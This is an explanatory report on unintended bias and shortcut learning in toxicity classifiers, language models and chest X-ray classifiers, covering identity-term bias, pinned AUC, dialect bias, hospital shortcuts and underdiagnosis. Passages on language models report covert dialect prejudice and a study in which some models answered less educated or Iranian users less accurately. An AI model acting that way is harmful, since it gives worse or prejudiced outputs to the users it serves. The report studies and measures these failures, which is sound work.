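Users soon found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay black woman" got high scores. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that the training comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words or other offensive language. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model did well on its test data, and Jigsaw's team had checked the human raters' labels on the training comments. Only a second audit showed that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled "toxic". Those labels may all have been correct, in which case the fault would lie in the choice of comments, because people online often use these words in attacks and the collection had too few harmless uses to balance them.

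*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) counted identity terms in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model trained on these comments could reduce its errors by learning to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

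This would hardly show in results on the held-out test set. The set had 31,866 comments, so at the same frequencies about 160 would have contained "gay", and fewer than 70 of those would have been harmless. If the model had wrongly flagged all of the harmless ones, its overall false positive rate would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a gap for an identity term, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", which is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]", which is toxic. Filling the templates with about 50 terms produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because only the term changes, any difference in score between two versions of a sentence must come from the term. Outsiders can run such a test without access to the model's training data. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google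 rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a trial of 198 phrases in English, French and German. The tool was much more likely to rate texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" as toxic than equivalent texts with other descriptions of the author.

### Retraining with more harmless comments

To test whether the mix of comments had caused the errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with that of the whole collection. They balanced short and long comments separately, because short comments were more often toxic and the network was sensitive to length. They assumed that article text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages added, to test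 whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each of the three models ten times.

| | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gaps in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed gaps in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

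The last two rows are sums of the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate. No gap can exceed 1 and there are about 50 terms, so the sums presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap in false positive rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

Adding the random passages did not help, which is good evidence that the balance of harmless and toxic uses mattered, not just the amount of text. Few outside audits can show dataset dependence so directly. But about 70% of the summed gap in false positives remained in the balanced model, possibly because articles read differently from comments. The model may have learned that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose without fully applying this to conversation. Held-out AUC was nearly the same for all three models, so it was no reason to prefer the balanced one.

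### Pinned AUC and the published card

The card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" compares version 1 of Perspective's classifier with version 5, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues report that version 1 performed poorly for several identity terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and that version 5 performed more evenly across terms. They take this as a reason to update a card with every release. The card recommends the classifier for supporting human moderators and rules out fully automated moderation. The card notes that its results come from template sentences, which cover only a small set of very specific comments.

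The card uses pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had invented for this purpose. Ordinary AUC within a subgroup does not detect a shift in all of the subgroup's scores, so pinned AUC compares the subgroup with the whole test set. The tester merges equal-sized samples from the two and calculates the AUC of the merged set. In an invented example, Dixon and colleagues gave comments containing "short" higher scores than comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC within each group was 0.93, but the pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

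In March 2019, two months after the conference where Mitchell and colleagues presented the card, some of the same developers reported a fault in the measure in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They explain that a pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Two compare harmless with toxic comments, one within the background and one within the subgroup. The other two compare harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments, and harmless subgroup comments with toxic background comments. Each AUC's weight is its share of all harmless-toxic pairs, so it depends on how many toxic comments each sample happens to contain.

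Suppose a model scores 100 background comments, 50 harmless and 50 toxic, and 100 subgroup comments. Harmless comments score 0.1 in the background and 0.6 in the subgroup. Half of the toxic background comments score 0.4 and half score 0.8, while toxic subgroup comments score 0.9. Three of the four AUCs are perfect. The fourth, which compares harmless subgroup comments with toxic background comments, is 0.5 because the model ranks only half of those pairs correctly.

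| Subgroup sample | Pairs in the failing comparison | All pairs | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless, 90 toxic | 10 × 50 = 500 | 60 × 140 = 8,400 | 0.97 |
| 50 harmless, 50 toxic | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 0.875 |
| 90 harmless, 10 toxic | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 140 × 60 = 8,400 | 0.73 |

The model and its bias are the same in every row, but the result ranges from nearly perfect to poor because the mix of test comments differs. Borkan and colleagues demonstrated this effect on the real classifier. When they randomly removed half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", Version 1's pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

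The card's templates were half toxic for every term, so this fault did not distort its comparison of versions. Even with balanced data, pinned AUC gives a serious failure only a quarter of the weight. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by the same developers, proposed reporting the component AUCs separately. The table combines figures from their two papers, which compare version 1 with version 6. The columns on the right show the comparison that failed in the example above.

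| Term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 | Harmless with term vs toxic background, version 1 | Harmless with term vs toxic background, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Version 1 gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic background sentence more than half the time, although a pinned AUC of 0.85 looks like only a moderate weakness. Version 6 did much better on this comparison, scoring such sentences below most toxic ones, but it still scored a harmless sentence containing "gay" higher than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time (98% in version 1).

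Tests on real comments revealed more bias than tests on templates. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums, and raters recorded the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Version 6 of Jigsaw's model did better than version 1 for most identities on short comments, which Jigsaw had mainly targeted when it added training data. Performance changed much less across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for the groups whose results did not improve, such as Black and Asian people.

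A model card based on this dataset of real comments could have stated its data, measure and results correctly and still made the model look better than it was. About 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexual people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. With that mix, the comparison that version 1 failed would make up only about 10% of a pinned AUC, rather than the 25% it made up in the balanced templates. Readers could not have found the error by checking the card's figures. Developers therefore need to test the measure itself, as Borkan and colleagues did when they kept the model fixed and changed only the mix of cases.

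### The end of the service

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on 31 December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another service.

The closure also affects researchers, who used Perspective as a measurement tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. They found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a log of changes or letting users keep an old version. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the rescoring changed the order of 37 language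 models in a published ranking. Results in a model card for version 5 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a later model released under the same name.

*Toxic Bias* found that a moderator relying on Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German, on average, as in English translation. Perspective also flagged African American English too often, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Outsiders could measure such differences but could not tell whether they came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments or under what instructions. In Jigsaw's defence, Hartmann and colleagues point out that it published model cards, training data and its own findings of bias, and that competitors may have worse faults that nobody can inspect. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which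 will let researchers study its past outputs but not run new tests.

Perspective's errors may persist in language models after the service ends, because several developers used it to remove toxic text from training data. If the filter flags harmless writing in a dialect, the model is trained on less of that dialect. Evaluators who then grade the model with Perspective cannot detect what the filter removed.

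### African American English and the raters' labels

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many Black Americans speak it, but not all do, and some other people speak it too. In one example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless.

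Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places those tweets came from. The estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for "abusive" in the larger collection were 26.0% and 4.5%.

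The disadvantage for African American English shows up only in the false positive rate. Comparing accuracy would have suggested the opposite, since the classifier trained on the smaller collection was 94.3% accurate on African American English and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned English. Accuracy was presumably higher on African American English because so many of those tweets were labeled "offensive" that predicting this label was usually right.

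Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on two sets of tweets from outside the training data. In a set of 56 million, the classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive about twice as often as white-aligned ones. In a smaller set whose users had reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive". Neither set had toxicity labels, so the comparison depends on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a separate 2019 study that found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

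The labels themselves are in doubt for dialect, whereas for identity terms they could be correct even if the mix of comments was wrong. Sap and colleagues had workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. Without extra information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the instructions influence the labels, but it does not establish which set of labels is right.

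*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The raters' own race made no difference, so hiring a more diverse group may not be enough to correct the labels. A held-out test set has the same problem as the training data if the same raters labelled it. If they label a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier does too, the error counts as a correct answer, so the 46.3% may be an underestimate.

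### Matched-guise tests of language models

Language models do more than label comments, so counting false positives is not enough to test them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They put texts in African American English and in standard American English into prompts that never mention race, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

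Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with several wordings of each prompt. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". A second set used unrelated tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things.

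The models' associations with African American English were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans recorded in any of the American comparison surveys, which date back to 1933. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans explicitly, the newer models gave mostly positive adjectives. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious occupations. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

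Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of the hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, did not remove the prejudice either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models gave for African Americans when the group was named improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect barely changed, from about −1.1 to −1.0. This is only one pair of models, and they may have differed in other ways too.

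Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and artificially garbled text, and found that a general bias against nonstandard or misspelled writing could not adequately explain the results. The trials are open to a stronger objection, because no court would decide a case on a single tweet, and a model that chooses conviction in 62% of cases without any real evidence is unfit for the task in either dialect. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are constructed. The percentages are evidence that dialect alone can change a model's output, but they do not estimate how often it would change a real decision made with a full file of evidence.

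### Newer tests of dialect, language and background

Later studies agree that hidden bias persists but disagree about open bias. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of training on human feedback, repeated the matched-guise test. All of its models gave unfavourable adjectives for African Americans even when the prompt named the group, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found positive answers. The earlier result may therefore depend on the particular models or on how the developers trained them.

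*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The differences grew when the prompt included both versions of a tweet, and grew further when it also named the dialects. This last result is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' apparently contrary finding, because a model can learn to describe a group favorably and still rate text in its dialect lower. Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named a group of people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues' prompts named the dialect of the text being rated.

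Employers who use a model to rank applicants have reason to worry about side-by-side comparison. But the test may exaggerate the effect, because the two tweets differ only in dialect and the prompt asks for ratings of both. Real applicants' texts also differ in content, which gives a model another basis for its ratings. Across versions of Llama, the comparison did not consistently increase the hidden bias.

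Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the average differences for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated the two versions side by side. A developer who tested the retrained model only on single tweets could wrongly conclude that the training had solved the problem.

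Gaps also appear in the text that models write. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect used its grammatical features less than real speakers do. The content tended to be stereotyped but extremely positive, so a test that measured only positivity would have missed the stereotypes. Kondapally and colleagues summarise an older study of ten English dialects, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave worse responses to some dialects partly because the models understood those dialects less well.

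Models can also treat users differently because of what the users say about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) gave models short biographies of users before asking two sets of factual questions. In one experiment, each pair of biographies differed only in the user's education, and there were pairs for users from the United States and from Iran. GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly. Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users on both sets, and least accurate for the less educated user from Iran. Llama 3's accuracy fell on one set with every biography, so the presence of a biography may itself have interfered with its answers.

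These results are for 2024 models, and no comparable education test covers their successors. The three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested also date from 2024. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore shows that dialect gaps remained after safety training in several widely used models, but not how large those gaps are in the strongest current chatbots.

For some user attributes, a model fails by treating all users the same. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tested whether multilingual models adapt the language of their replies to users who mix two languages. The replies changed only slightly with the user's first language. Two of the models, EXAONE and Qwen, used practically the same mix of languages for users with limited, working and native proficiency in their second language. This can give users with limited proficiency replies that are hard to read, even though identical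 outputs would pass a dialect test. The acceptance criterion for a user attribute therefore has to specify whether the output should stay the same or change.

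## Chest X-ray classifiers moved between hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and the way their doctors record findings, so images from a second hospital are a demanding external test. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They knew of no earlier study that had tested neural networks that read X-rays on images from another hospital.

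| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Average age of patients | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Images labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

One network was trained on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. A fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals were held back for testing. The Indiana images served only as an external test. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

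| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own. Both also had lower AUCs in Indiana, but this could be due to chance because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals' images had by far the highest AUC at the hospitals it was trained on, 0.931, but its AUC fell significantly to 0.815 in Indiana.

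When Zech and colleagues tested the same network separately on each of the two hospitals that supplied its training data, it scored 0.733 and 0.805 rather than 0.931. With a threshold that catches 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set. With thresholds set the same way for each hospital, it wrongly flagged 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both NIH and Indiana.

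### How a hospital becomes a sign of disease

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

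A network that recognises the hospital can use it as a shortcut only if the hospitals differ in prevalence, the share of images that show the disease. In the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 to 1 for a Mount Sinai image, 43 times the odds of 0.012 to 1 for an NIH image. Training penalises scores that are far from the right answer, so a network can reduce its errors by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score, whatever the lungs look like. Suppose an NIH image has shadows that multiply the odds of pneumonia by ten. The probability of pneumonia is then about 11%, still far below the 34% for a Mount Sinai image with no evidence either way. Ranking the Mount Sinai image higher is correct on average, and it raises the AUC on any test set with the same mix of hospitals. At a third hospital, all the images come from one place, so the adjustment cannot help to separate ill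 patients from healthy ones. It may make the separation worse if some of the images happen to look more like Mount Sinai's than others do.

The hospital shortcut can produce a good score without any medical information from the images. A program that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one other image, that are ranked correctly, with ties counting as half. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so in 73% of pairs the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and the program ranked them correctly. In another 25%, both images came from the same hospital and tied. Adding half of that 25% to the 73% gives about 0.86.

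To check that prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
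| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal gains are well established. The losses in Indiana are less certain, because each of those AUCs could be wrong by nearly 0.1 in either direction. In the full data, pooling did no visible harm there, since the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana AUC of the three, but it clearly made the estimate of how well the network would work elsewhere less accurate.

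The problem remains when a model is trained and tested within one hospital. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

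A classifier's AUC can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites, and many of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Removing a suspected cue gives better evidence of a shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its predictions did not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. This network did better at an outside hospital than a standard one.

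Models still commonly perform worse at new sites. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) in external tests, while sensitivity (the share of ill patients found) mostly stayed above 85%.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and many researchers took all their positives from one collection and all their negatives from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, with positives from a collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negatives from the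 NIH collection. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks had as large a drop, so complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients whose lungs looked normal were not the cause either.

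They then edited the images, a type of test that D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive. When they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

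Some of the performance that the models kept on the Spanish data was probably also due to shortcuts. Positive and negative images differed in how patients were positioned, and the difference was similar in both datasets. Networks could also identify a patient's sex from the images in either dataset. If more men than women test positive at every hospital, a model can perform better at all of them by identifying men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, and that an external test alone may not reveal a bad model.

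Drawing images from one region did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on outside images. The negatives in that data came from one hospital, and the positives came from several hospitals in different years. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Testers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a disease model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular public COVID-19 dataset but not in three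 others that medical professionals had curated.

It is unclear how much harm these models did. DeGrave told his university department (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed at least one such model, but perhaps only for research.

### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass an external test if the shortcut is available in every hospital. One possible shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall). Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.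 The collection had no label for drains, so patients without one were a hidden subgroup until the radiologist labelled the test images for drains.

The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (These figures cannot all come from the same comparison, because 80% of the cases had drains and the overall AUC would be about 0.91 if the negative images were the same.) Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The relevant figure for a hospital that wants warning of new cases is therefore 0.77, since the overall result mostly reflects patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

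A model can also perform worse on a hidden subgroup without relying on a shortcut, because some cases are harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, where doctors most need help.

A hidden subgroup can make a model look biased against a visible one. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers worked better for one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that men and women differed in how often they had chest drains. The performance gap was statistically significant before the researchers balanced the sexes for drains (p < 0.001) but not afterward (p > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, although a non-significant result does not prove that the gap was gone. A developer who saw only the results by sex might have added more images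 of the disadvantaged sex without addressing the cause.

*Mask of truth* (2024) describes a more general check for such cues. The researchers covered parts of each image and found that networks could still classify chest X-rays from regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. In glaucoma detection, however, the same performance analysis missed a shortcut that was present, so passing it is weak evidence that a model uses no shortcuts.

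### The underdiagnosis dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, compared model errors between groups of patients. They trained networks on the NIH images, on MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, on CheXpert from Stanford, and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They focused on the label "no finding", meaning that an image shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so they used the label's false positive rate as the underdiagnosis rate.

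In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The estimate for patients over 80 came from only 37 test images, and the NIH Clinical Center admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

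The model called healthy patients ill less often in the groups where it more often missed illness. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was merely less accurate for a group should make more errors of both kinds.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the make-up of the data could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose the evidence in the lungs gives each patient a health score, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ill patients and 2 for healthy ones. A model correctly combines this score with each group's rate of healthy patients and calls a patient healthy if the probability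 exceeds 50%. It would wrongly call 1.1% of the ill White women and 4.8% of the ill Black women healthy, and 62% of the healthy White women and 37% of the healthy Black women ill. The two error rates move in opposite directions even though the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

Errors in the labels are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 patients in one group have a subtle disease, and their doctors recorded "no finding" for 60 of them. The images look alike, so a model trained on these records may learn to call all 100 healthy. Tested against similar records, it would appear to make 40 errors, when it actually makes 100. A model that detected the disease in every patient would appear to make 60. Because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, their training and test labels had the same faults. They acknowledged that the labels might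 contain doctors' biases. Software had also extracted the labels from written reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues cite a check against radiologists in which the Stanford "no finding" label had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, with 1 as the best) of only 0.76.

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause, without suggesting that the models are fair. Different thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for unequal disease rates, but fixing biased labels requires new ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider unequal underdiagnosis harmful whatever the disease rates. They object to separate thresholds because thresholds for small groups are unreliable and racial categories have unclear boundaries. Both positions are compatible with the data. An ill young woman in the example above faces a higher risk of being sent home, even if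 the model's probabilities are correct.

To separate the explanations, several radiologists who did not know the patients' groups or the original reports would relabel the test images, using CT scans or later diagnoses to settle doubtful cases. Testers would then compare patients matched for age, disease and severity. If the gap disappears, the groups' different mixes of illness had caused it. If it persists at a common threshold but both groups have the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives at other thresholds, unequal disease rates are the likely cause. If the new labels show that the old reports missed disease mainly in one group, and the model misses the same disease, the model has reproduced the doctors' errors.

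Later studies have carried out parts of this test. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compares nine models' scores for COVID-19 severity with radiologists' scores on X-rays of 814 patients. Eight of the nine models agreed with the radiologists significantly better for some subgroups than for others, so gaps also occur when the labels do not come from software. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because many subgroups were compared. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so differences in that mix cannot create a gap. Glocker, who had co-written the reply, also found gaps in the Stanford data. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, he and his colleagues measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive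 rate at a common threshold. Performance was 6.8–7.8% below the subgroup average for women on "no finding" and 10.7–11.6% below for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

### Whether fairness survives a move

Developers can reduce such gaps during training, but the reduction appears mostly at the hospital that supplied the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston images with six training methods, several designed to make models fairer. The models detected an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or "no finding". The fairness gap was the difference between groups in the share of ill patients missed for the three diseases, and in the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding".

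With ordinary training, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Several of the fairer methods nearly closed the gaps on held-out Boston images with little loss of AUC. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, and weak for three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, so a developer could have relied on the Boston result for that combination. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

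Yang and colleagues trained one model on the Stanford images to predict "no finding", and its underdiagnosis rates for men and women there were practically equal. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them.

Developers often have no data from the hospitals where a model will be used, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose models using only the original data. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict patients' age, sex or race from a model's internal features. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model for which these predictions were least accurate led to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. But the fairer models often had worse calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and actual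 frequencies) in some groups than in others. The objection about labels applies here too, since the Boston and Stanford labels also came from written reports, and a gap that appears at a new hospital may partly reflect a change in how doctors describe their patients.

### Medical foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often with their reports, that others adapt to particular tasks. This wider training has not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rates on the Boston images differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

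Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match X-rays with text. Performance varied more by age than by sex or race. Five of the six detected pneumothorax better when patients had a chest drain, so these models probably still use the drain as a shortcut, as earlier classifiers did. The exception, CXR-CLIP, could not detect pneumothorax on the Boston images (AUC 0.45, where 0.5 is chance), so the drain could make little difference to its performance.

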